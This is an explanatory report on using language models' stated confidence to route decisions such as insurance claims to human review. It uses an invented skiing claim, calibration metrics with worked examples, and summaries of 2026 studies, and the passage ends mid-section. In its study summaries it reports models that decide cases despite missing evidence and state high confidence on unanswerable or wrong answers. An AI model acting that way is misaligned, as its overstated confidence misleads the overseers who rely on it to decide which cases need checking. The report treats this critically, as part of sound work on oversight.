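# Confidence thresholds for AI decisions: what average stated confidence means, and why unanimous but unsure answers should be flagged

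## From a model's stated confidence to a decision

A language model can give a probability that its answer is right. This is its *stated confidence*, which much of the research literature calls verbalised confidence. Getting it takes little more than an extra line in the prompt. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ended every multiple-choice question with a request for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100. The method works with any model that returns text, including commercial models whose internal probabilities the customer cannot see.

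Organisations use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to check, because they cannot check them all. A firm that handles thousands of claims or loan applications will often set an *acceptance threshold*. The system asks the model for an answer and a confidence on each case, accepts the answer if the confidence is at or above the threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a reviewer. *Coverage* is the share of decisions that the system accepts without review, and the *accepted error rate* is the share of those accepted decisions that are wrong. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, but it reduces the accepted error rate only if wrong answers tend to carry lower confidence than right ones.

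Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a system of this kind for content moderation. Their model assigns each post one of four codes (no, yes, inconclusive evidence, inconclusive definition) and a confidence from 0 to 100. A second, much simpler model uses these outputs and the probabilities that the first model assigned to the codes to estimate the chance that the first model is right. A threshold on that estimate determines whether a person sees the post. A post coded "inconclusive evidence" goes to a senior reviewer, while "inconclusive definition" indicates a gap in the written policy and prompts a change to the guidelines.

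When the file lacks a fact, though, a reviewer is not much help unless they go and get it. So a system needs to be able to ask for information, as well as accept and escalate. *Unknown is not normal* (2026), which deals with clinical risk scores, reports that with 30% of the values missing, a system that asked for every missing value had an accuracy of 0.997, compared with 0.899 for one that treated missing values as normal. Asking took about 1.9 questions per case instead of 0.3, and both figures assume that the software extracts the recorded values without error.

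Systems that don't check for missing evidence tend to decide anyway. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a benchmark run of 23,000 credit-compliance cases. In 15.6% of them, not all the sources needed for a conclusion had responded, so the correct outcome was to escalate. A pipeline that didn't check which sources had responded still decided 55.1% of those cases. Adding a layer to judge and recover evidence reduced that share to 6.5%.

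### An invented insurance claim

The example used from here on is invented. A traveller breaks her wrist while skiing and claims the cost of treatment. The insurer's general policy wording excludes winter sports unless the customer has bought an optional extra. Her policy schedule, a document specific to her, would show whether she bought it. AA Insurance tells its own policyholders that the schedule lists the type of cover, the excess, any optional extras and any limits. The traveller's schedule is missing from the file.

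Five models separately review the same file to determine whether the policy covers a claim. All five answer "not covered", with stated confidences of 0.62, 0.58, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.56. These five models are a *panel*. Their *average stated confidence* is the mean of each member's stated confidence in its own answer, which here is 3.00 / 5 = 0.60.

The outcome for the traveller depends on the rule. A majority vote refuses her claim five to nil, while a threshold of 0.80 on average stated confidence sends it to a person. An insurer may also treat refusals differently from payments. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, potential rejections of its Australian food-spoilage claims go to experienced claims handlers. Only the schedule would settle the matter, and none of these rules obtains it.

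The setting is fairly realistic. Gibson (2026), in *AI will see travel insurance the first sector to fully automate*, reports a GlobalData poll in which nearly half of insurance professionals saw travel policies as uniquely suited to end-to-end automation. According to Travel Weekly's *AI is shortening Allianz's insurance claims process*, Allianz Partners counts 65% of its claims as eligible for automated processing and uses AI to review most claims and recommend them for approval. Models also make many mistakes when claim files are complete. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on such files for car, property and health insurance, and they got between 74.23% and 80.19% of the payout decisions right. Human claims experts got 96.79% right on a sample of the same cases.

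The average alone hides something. Had one of the five models answered "covered" at 0.60, with the other four averaging the same, the panel's average would still be 0.60. A system therefore has to read agreement and confidence together, which gives four combinations:

| | High average confidence | Low average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer from all** | The file may well settle the question, unless the models share an error. | The models lean the same way on a file that may not settle the question. |
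| **Different answers** | Each model may find the file clear while reading an ambiguous rule or conflicting documents in its own way. | The case may be hard or the evidence evenly balanced, so that no answer has much behind it. |

The skiing claim belongs in the top right cell. This report calls that cell *low-confidence unanimity*, meaning that every panel member gives the same answer and the average stated confidence is below a set floor. One possible cause is missing information, as in the skiing claim, which was invented that way. But if these five models rarely state more than 0.65 about anything, almost every unanimous case will land in that cell, whether or not the models have a schedule.

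### Calibration and discrimination

"High" and "low" therefore mean little until someone has compared the models' past confidences with how their answers turned out. The comparison has two parts, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Real models are often poorly calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found an average confidence of 88% but an accuracy of 79%. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, so it guarantees nothing about any single claim.

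*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the confidence values themselves. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a pipeline that lacks it. The pipeline decides appeals and labels its own confidence, and it gave the label "high" to 72 of 103 correct decisions and 23 of 36 incorrect ones. If the operator had accepted only the "high" cases, 23 of the 95 accepted decisions (24%) would have been wrong, compared with 26% with no filter. Sending the other 44 cases to review would have barely lowered the error rate among accepted decisions.

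Three measures are standard. For each of *N* answers, let *p* be the stated confidence and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the two:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. The main advantage of this scoring method is that a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability, so overstating or understating its confidence doesn't help.

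*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *M* is the number of bins and |*B*<sub>m</sub>| is the number of answers in bin *m*. The result depends on where the bins begin and end, and researchers rarely justify that choice (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*).

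The third measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name is forbidding but the idea is a bet, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. With ties worth half a win, as in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), it is

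$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

where *p*<sup>+</sup> is the confidence of the right answer and *p*<sup>−</sup> that of the wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

### Ten answers, worked through

Take ten earlier claims, also invented, on which one model gave an answer and the insurer later established the truth:

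| Claim | Stated confidence | Right? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.60 | yes | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.90 | yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.60 | no | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.90 | yes | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.60 | yes | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.90 | yes | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.60 | no | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.90 | yes | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.60 | yes | 0.16 |

The last column adds up to 1.25 over ten answers, so the Brier score is 0.125. For ECE, put the answers at 0.90 in one bin and the answers at 0.60 in another. All five answers at 0.90 are right, so the gap in that bin is 0.10. Three of the five at 0.60 are right, so that bin has no gap. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. For AUROC, pairing each of the eight right answers with each of the two wrong ones gives sixteen pairs, of which ten are wins and six are ties. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

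A second model gives the same ten answers but states 0.80 every time, which is its overall accuracy. All ten answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so its ECE is zero, better than the first model's. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) prove the general case in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*: if a model always states its overall accuracy α, the only gap is α − α. But every pair of answers is tied in confidence, so AUROC is 0.5 and the stated confidence doesn't help find the two mistakes.

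A threshold of 0.80 accepts five of the first model's answers, all of them right, and sends the other five to review. The second model's confidence is constant, so the same threshold accepts all ten of its answers, including both errors, while a threshold of 0.81 accepts none. The second model does have a worse Brier score, 0.16 against 0.125, because the score rewards discrimination as well as calibration.

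A constant stated confidence can also match a model's average accuracy without matching its accuracy on any particular group of cases. In *InsClaimBench*, Kimi-K2.6 was right on 86.80% of car claims and 69.91% of medical claims. If it always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence, it would be underconfident on car claims and overconfident on medical ones.

Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. With enough answers known to be right or wrong, an operator can fit a curve that converts each stated confidence into the accuracy observed at that level. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), such a curve cut the ECE of four models' stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to between 0.005 and 0.032. Their AUROC had been between 0.53 and 0.60, and rescaling could not improve it, because AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the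 answers and the rescaling kept that ranking the same. For routing decisions, the low AUROC is more worrying than the high ECE, and an operator who checks only ECE after the repair would miss it.

### Why 0.60 depends on the number of possible answers

The skiing claim has two possible answers, so blind guessing would be right half the time, and the panel's 0.60 on "not covered" is ten percentage points above that. If the probabilities add up to one, "covered" has the remaining 0.40. On a question with four possible answers, guessing would be right a quarter of the time, and 0.60 would be thirty-five points above that. The remaining 0.40 could also be split among three answers, leaving the next most likely one with as little as 0.13.

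A stated confidence of 0.60 is closer to guessing when there are two possible answers than when there are four. Guessing between two answers gives 0.50, so 0.60 is 20% of the way from guessing to certainty (0.10 of 0.50). Guessing among four gives 0.25, so 0.60 is 47% of the way (0.35 of 0.75). This difference doesn't affect the acceptance decision taken alone, because a calibrated 0.60 means four wrong answers in ten either way. But it does affect how to interpret the file, since 0.60 suggests the model was nearly guessing if there were two answers and had a clear favourite if there were four.

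A guess should have a confidence of 0.50 only if the two outcomes are equally common. If the insurer refuses 60% of skiing claims, a model could ignore the file, answer "not covered" with 0.60 confidence every time, and be perfectly calibrated.

It is also unsafe to assume that a model's confidences in the other answers add up to the remaining probability. Matta and colleagues checked whether one model's stated confidences in its different answers to the same factual question added up to one. On average the sum was off by about five, because the model gave near-certain confidence to several rival answers. Michael and colleagues partly avoided this problem on their multiple-choice questions by asking for a probability for every option and dividing each by the sum when the total wasn't one. In the skiing claim, a model that stated 0.60 for "not covered" and, when asked, 0.60 for "covered" would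 end up at 0.50 for each, which favors neither answer.

A confidence floor chosen on yes-or-no questions will not carry over to questions with more possible answers. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), which measured confidence from models' internal probabilities, found that average confidence and accuracy both fell as the number of options grew, and that confidence fell faster. If the floor stayed fixed, adding options would push more cases below it, even if the case files were just as complete.

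## Asking for confidence and checking whether it is calibrated

Several things, including the number of possible answers and the wording of the request, can change stated confidence even when the case stays the same. An operator therefore has to choose one way of asking and keep to it before comparing the stated confidence with whether the answers were correct.

### Ways of asking

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave the models three reference points for stating their confidence: 100 for certainty, 50 for a coin flip and 25 for a random guess among four options. An insurer that copied the prompt for the skiing claim would have to remove the 25, because that claim has only two possible answers.

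The main alternative to asking a model for a number is asking it to state its confidence in words, such as "fairly confident". *Revisiting uncertainty estimation and calibration of large language models* (2025) compared the two across 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard set of exam-style questions. Confidence in words was better calibrated than stated numbers and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A threshold still needs a number, so someone has to assign one to each phrase. The safest value is the share of past answers with that phrase that turned out to be right.

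The choice of format matters because different formats can give conflicting results for the same model. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested three formats on five small Qwen2.5 models: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass earned nothing. Before running the test, they said the rankings from any two formats should correlate at 0.60 or more. The actual correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25.

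Under the third format's scoring, a model that is right with probability *p* has an expected score of *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2 from answering, so it should answer whenever *p* is above two thirds. The models stated confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 numeric replies, yet on those same questions they chose to pass 26.8% of the time.

A model can be asked for its confidence before or after it tries a problem. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked beforehand in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, using open conjectures in geometry. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling and gave each a probability of success. On the 87 that remained after an audit, those probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714. Asking beforehand is useful for deciding which problems to give a model. In claims handling, an answer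 already exists by the time anyone needs a confidence, so it makes more sense to ask about that answer.

The request for a confidence level can go in the same prompt as the question or in a second call. Another method is to ask the model in a second call whether its answer is true, then read the probability it gives to the word "True". *Not One Belief* (2026) found that this method ranked correct answers well in conversations. It requires access to the model's internal probabilities.

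A second call should repeat the answer exactly as the model wrote it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) supplied answers to five open models and asked only for the probability. Giving a model back its own answer changed its confidence by at most 0.022, but replacing a correct answer with a more standard spelling of it raised confidence by 0.114 on average. The standard correct answer got only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 22% of pairs it got less. So stated confidence is a weak tool for checking an answer the model didn't write, at least in models of this size.

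Some replies contain no usable number. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored these as a random answer at 25%, because leaving them out would make a model that refuses the hard questions look better than it is. GPT-5 Nano's refusal rate was 18.7%. Most refusals across the benchmark came on questions about the exact words of well-known books, often on copyright grounds.

If a reply lacks a usable confidence score, a live system can ask once more and then send the case to a reviewer instead of inventing a number. Forcing replies into a fixed format can prevent most of these failures. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) used this method with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and all 5,646 of the model's replies were usable at the first attempt.

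### How far the protocol moves the result

Researchers often compare stated confidence with *token confidence*, the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. Kim and Kang showed that this comparison is fragile. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and whether it was marked right or wrong the same, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring token confidence. Five models and four question sets gave them 20 comparisons.

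Switching from the bare question to the prompt that had produced the answer shifted the gap in ECE between the two kinds of confidence by 0.287 on average, when the gap itself had averaged 0.304. The AUROC gap had averaged 0.145 and shifted by 0.189. On each metric, which kind of confidence performed better changed in 8 of the 20 comparisons. Average token confidence rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so a threshold that suited one prompt would be useless under the other.

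That experiment held stated confidence fixed, whereas *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) varied the prompt and also measured stated confidence. Its main results come from five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each tested under five wordings. On MMLU-Pro, where these models answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal left every model overconfident, and four of the five changed by less than 0.10. On easier questions, the overconfidence was much smaller or absent.

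Other results depended heavily on the wording. Under one paraphrase of the task, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of replies on one benchmark and 0.6% on another. Under three other wordings, it usually cleared the study's 80% minimum. Moving the instruction away from the text being classified lowered the models' accuracy by 6 to 47 points on two benchmarks of short texts. If a developer tidies up a prompt after someone has checked its calibration, the result of that check may no longer hold.

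Marking errors can make a model look badly calibrated. Karmakar and Chatterjee's marking script looked for the answer letter at the start of the reply or of its last line. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, measured accuracy on a science benchmark fell from 71–90% to 10–20%, and most of that loss disappeared when they changed the script. An operator who compared the models' stated confidence with the original marks would conclude that they were wildly overconfident.

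### What ConfidenceBench found

ffrench-Constant wrote the 200 questions in *ConfidenceBench* by hand, and the team kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. There are 50 in each of four categories. Spatial questions ask, for example, where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table. Others require exact arithmetic or a particular word from a famous book. The last 50 are "unknowable": they ask for facts that a model could get only from someone who was there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Fifteen models answered the whole set three times.

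Their Brier scores ran from 0.103 to 0.367. A model that guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the fifteen scored worse than that.

The guessing baseline is slightly odd because it describes a model that is right only a quarter of the time, and all fifteen models were right more than half the time. A more informative comparison is with a model that has the same overall accuracy *a* and always states *a* as its confidence, which scores *a*(1 − *a*). Among these fifteen, that score is harder to beat than 0.1875 only for models with accuracy above 75%. The last column below gives the score for six of them.

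| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five models that scored worse than guessing, but its confidences were still better than using one constant confidence for every answer. The confidences of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were worse than a constant, so an operator would have done better to ignore them. The top two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini, tied on Brier score. Gemini got more answers right, but Claude Opus 4.6 matched its score because its confidences better indicated which answers were wrong.

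One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question. The volunteer got 70.5% right with a Brier score of 0.105, behind only the top two models, but one person's result is weak evidence of how well people do in general.

The unknowable questions come closest to the skiing claim, since the model has no access to the fact that decides them. The better models mostly lowered their stated confidence to 25% on these questions. This was too low, because they picked the right option far more often than one time in four. Presumably some colours are likelier than others for a kiosk, so an informed guess beats a random one, and an answer with low confidence can still have a decent chance of being right. The drop in confidence is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to read low confidence as a sign of a missing fact, but the prompt had told the models that 25 means guessing,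 which made the right response easy to find.

### Newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which are often overconfident too. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave GPT-6 Sol four sets of medical questions and asked for a probability for every option. The average probability it gave its chosen answer was 8.4 to 16.0 percentage points above its accuracy, depending on the benchmark and whether it reasoned first. On 1,373 exam questions, with reasoning on, it was right 82.7% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 97.3%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.146 with reasoning and 0.145 without.

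An acceptance threshold of 0.90 would have accepted 93.2% of those exam answers, including 180 of the 237 wrong ones. When GPT-6 Sol stated a confidence between 0.80 and 0.90, it was right only 41.1% of the time. Its stated confidence was much better for ranking answers than for estimating how likely they were to be right. The AUROC was 0.80, and 94.2% of the answers in the most confident 53% were right.

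The same exam includes 162 questions whose correct answer is "I don't know or cannot answer". GPT-6 Sol chose that option for 8.6% of them, which leaves 148 errors. The other questions account for only 89 errors, so at least 91 of the 148 must have had a stated probability of 0.90 or more. A frontier model can state high confidence in its answer to an unanswerable question, and a minimum confidence threshold would not flag these errors.

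Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied a different task, checking text for made-up content, in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. They found that the GPT-6 models were more overconfident than specialised models that return only a verdict and a probability.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence between 90 and 100 for almost every answer, while Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely. GPT-5.6 Sol was less confident in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tested whether six models could tell a writer's age. Its stated confidence averaged 62, compared with 68 for Claude Fable 5 and 88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model's confidence barely varied and was almost unrelated to whether its answer was right. The correlation was +0.12 for Claude Fable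 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was slightly more confident when wrong. The evidence for Google is older, since both this study and *ConfidenceBench* used Gemini 3.1.

GPT-5.6 Sol's typical confidence was over 90 on one task and 62 on another. A general figure for a model's overconfidence is not reliable for a new use, so an insurer has to measure it on insurance claims.

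### Repeated samples and internal probes

There are two main alternatives to asking a model for its confidence. One is to ask it the same question several times, with some randomness, and measure how often it gives the same answer. The other is to train a *probe*, a small classifier, on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the prompt).

Ghosh and colleagues compared all three on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. They used a standard way of splitting the Brier score, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

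$$\text{BS} \approx \underbrace{\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}(\bar p_b-\bar y_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}(\bar y_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here bin *b* holds *n*<sub>b</sub> of the *N* answers, with average confidence *p̄*<sub>b</sub> and accuracy *ȳ*<sub>b</sub>. The overall accuracy is *ȳ*. Reliability is a calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the bins' accuracies are from the overall accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how hard the questions are for the model.

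| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (five labels) | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE but was the least useful. After correction it stayed close to the average accuracy, and in nine of ten groups of questions it never went above 0.50. This kept its calibration error low but did little to separate good answers from bad ones. Agreement among samples had twice the resolution but cost about ten times as much to run. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that nobody should route decisions on stated confidence alone. That is fair for these models, which had between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, but the AUROC of 0.80 for GPT-6 Sol suggests that larger ones can do better.

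Cacioli (2026) reports a far larger advantage for sampling on another small model, Gemma 3 4B, in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. On trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.554 for stated confidence, 0.805 for a probe and 0.999 for ten repeated samples. An operator couldn't reach the last figure, though, because Cacioli counted how many of the ten samples were *correct*, which requires the answer key. Without the key, an operator can only count how many samples agree, and all ten can agree on the same wrong answer.

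Some variations on sampling take less compute. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested, among other things, a score from changing the order of the answer options. When a small Qwen3 model answered only the 80% of questions that looked safest, its accuracy was 55.9% using this score to select them and 53.7% using a measure from a single pass. A simple correction of the original numbers improved calibration more than any of these scores, and it needed no extra compute to run.

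None of the three methods would find the missing schedule in the skiing claim. Samples and probes are based on the same file as the first attempt. They may be better than stated confidence at showing that the model is unsure, but they don't show why.

### Why the stated number is often wrong

A probe can predict whether a model's answer is correct better than the model's stated confidence can, which raises the question of why the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fitted one linear probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it states. Each probe is a set of weights on the activations, so it defines a direction in activation space.

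The first probe worked fairly well. In Qwen2.5-7B, its output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, even though nobody had asked the model about confidence. If the stated number drew on the same information, the two directions should be similar. But their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so the two signals look unrelated, but this doesn't show that the model is hiding what it knows. When Miao and Ungar compared ten directions for each signal instead of one, the average angle was still close to that between random directions.

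Their intervention is stronger evidence. When they added the confidence direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, its average stated confidence on maths problems rose from 45 to 86, and when they subtracted it, confidence fell to 18. They then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to shift the activations for each question. This cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. The models therefore held usable information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence didn't reflect. Extracting it required access to the model's internals and 50 generated ratings per question, so it isn't a practical fix for most firms.

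Miao and Ungar also report that the directions for confidence and accuracy align less well when a model is asked to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply. The similarity between the directions was as high as +0.26 when they asked for the rating alone and as low as −0.63 when they asked for both. They attribute this to interference from the reasoning, but their prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the measurements before the model had written anything. The experiment supports keeping the two requests in separate calls, though it doesn't test the more common arrangement, in which the model solves the problem and then rates its answer.

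The probes may also be detecting which questions are hard, rather than the model's self-knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether repeated answers would disagree. For factual questions, in 9 of 11 cases, a classifier given only the words of the question did as well as the probe at the depth where the probe first became useful. The probe may still be enough for an operator who only wants to know which answers to check.

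The other suspected cause is *post-training*, when developers take a model that has learned from large amounts of text and train it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI)* records that in 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this stage and less so after it. Miao and Ungar found a similar pattern in stated confidence. The base versions of Qwen and Llama averaged between 45 and 67 across four question sets, and the versions trained to follow instructions averaged about 88.

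Post-training can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also went through it and did best on *ConfidenceBench*. Size and reasoning seem to help. In each model family on the benchmark, the larger model of a generation had the lower Brier score. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort, with no real difference between the last two.

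### Correcting each model's numbers

An operator can correct the result with a curve fitted to past answers, even without knowing the cause. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* gives enough detail on Claude Fable 5 for a worked example. The table pools the audit's two sets of questions, one with clean evidence and one with buried evidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average stated | Right | Share right | Corrected confidence |
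|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59 | 7 | 42% | 2 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 60–79 | 10 | 72% | 9 | 90% | 0.70 |
| 80–89 | 46 | 86% | 30 | 65% | 0.70 |
| 90–100 | 178 | 94% | 164 | 92% | 0.92 |

Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when its stated confidence was 90 or above. When its stated confidence was between 80 and 89, it was right on only 65% of 46 answers. The 95% interval for that accuracy runs from about 51% to 77%, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance.

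Nine of the ten answers in the second row were right, a better record than in the row below it. But with only ten answers, the interval runs from about 60% to 98%, which is too wide to establish that lower confidence means a better answer. *Isotonic regression*, a common method of fitting the curve, keeps the corrected value from falling as the stated one rises. If neighbouring rows break that rule, it merges them. Here it merges the two middle rows into one, with 39 right out of 56, or 0.70.

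*Platt scaling* is the usual alternative. It fits a smooth S-shaped curve,

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

where *s* is the stated confidence, *q* is the corrected one, and the data determine *a* and *b*. With only two numbers to estimate it copes better with a small sample, but it can't follow an irregular pattern. Whichever method the operator uses, the corrected values need a check on answers that played no part in the fitting.

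Each model needs its own calibration curve. In the medical exam, GPT-6 Sol was right 41% of the time when it stated a confidence between 0.80 and 0.90. In the audit, Claude Fable 5 was right 65% of the time in almost the same range. The questions were different, so these results don't compare the two models fairly, but anyone who averaged the raw confidence scores would have counted both as roughly 0.85.

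The same applies to the invented skiing panel. Suppose the first model has been right on 80% of the claims where it stated about 0.60, and the second on 55%. Their similar scores of 0.62 and 0.58 then become 0.80 and 0.55. The first model usually understates its confidence, and its answer on this claim is likely to be right, while the second is nearly guessing.

A curve corrects the level of the numbers but adds no information. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) applied both methods to the token confidence of models that write code. The Brier scores improved a lot but ended up barely better than the score from always stating the overall pass rate. Isotonic regression can even discard a little information, because it gives the same value to all the answers it merges. In the table above, for example, a threshold can no longer separate an answer at 65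 from one at 85.

### Training a model to state better numbers

Training can in principle improve both calibration and discrimination, because it changes which answers get which confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do it with a version of the Brier score. The model answers a question and is about to write its confidence. At that point it has a probability *q*<sub>i</sub> of writing each whole number *i* from 0 to 100. Training reduces the squared error that the model should expect from that choice:

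$$\ell(q,y)=\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

with *y* equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose answers of this kind are right with probability *η*. The expected loss from writing *i* is then (*η* − *i*/100)² + *η*(1 − *η*). The second term doesn't depend on *i*, so the model does best to put all its probability on the number closest to *η*. It never needs to see a "correct" confidence, only whether its answers were right.

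Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on one set of questions, HotpotQA, and tested them on that set and four others. The average ECE over all five fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen. The gains also varied by question set. Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on HotpotQA but only from 0.147 to 0.139 on StrategyQA, and Qwen's stayed at 0.13 on school maths.

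Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies, has a different problem, which is that the model learns only from the confidence values it happens to state. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that before this training, three open models stated confidence below 0.50 in under 5% of their replies, even counting wrong answers. They also prove that the push towards or away from any confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model already states it. If a model says 0.30 once in a hundred replies, it learns very slowly that 0.30 would have been a better choice. In their run with Qwen3-8B, ECE fell during training but AUROC didn't rise.

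Their remedy is to train the model on a wide range of confidences before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and give each reply a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the reply's own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 20 times out of 50, its correct replies get a target of 0.70 and its wrong ones 0.20. They then pick training examples so that every target value appears equally often. After this training, all five reinforcement learning methods they tried gave better calibration and discrimination.

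Cacioli's preregistered experiment shows how training can go wrong without a wide range of confidence targets. For each of 2,000 trivia questions, he drew ten answers from Gemma 3 4B, converted the number of correct answers into a confidence target between 5% and 95%, and trained the model to state that confidence. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions on which its most frequent answer was correct. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model learned to answer 95%. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy dropped by 7.6 points.

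When he put the other 893 questions back, AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in random order stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets. But this second version wasn't part of the registered plan, and accuracy was again lower, by 7.5 points. The model had also learned to give only two confidence values. Its answers were right 77% of the time at 95% confidence and 22% of the time at 5%. Such a model could not have given a confidence of 0.60 in the skiing panel, and its numbers would need a fitted curve, as other models' numbers do.

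## What the average of several stated confidences means

Correction curves make the models' confidences comparable, but an insurer with five models still has five numbers for each claim and usually wants one. It can get one by averaging them. People use "average confidence" for several different figures, however, and none of them is necessarily the probability that the panel is right.

### Three averages

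The average stated confidence is the average over the models for one decision, so it describes a single claim. In the skiing example, it was 0.60.

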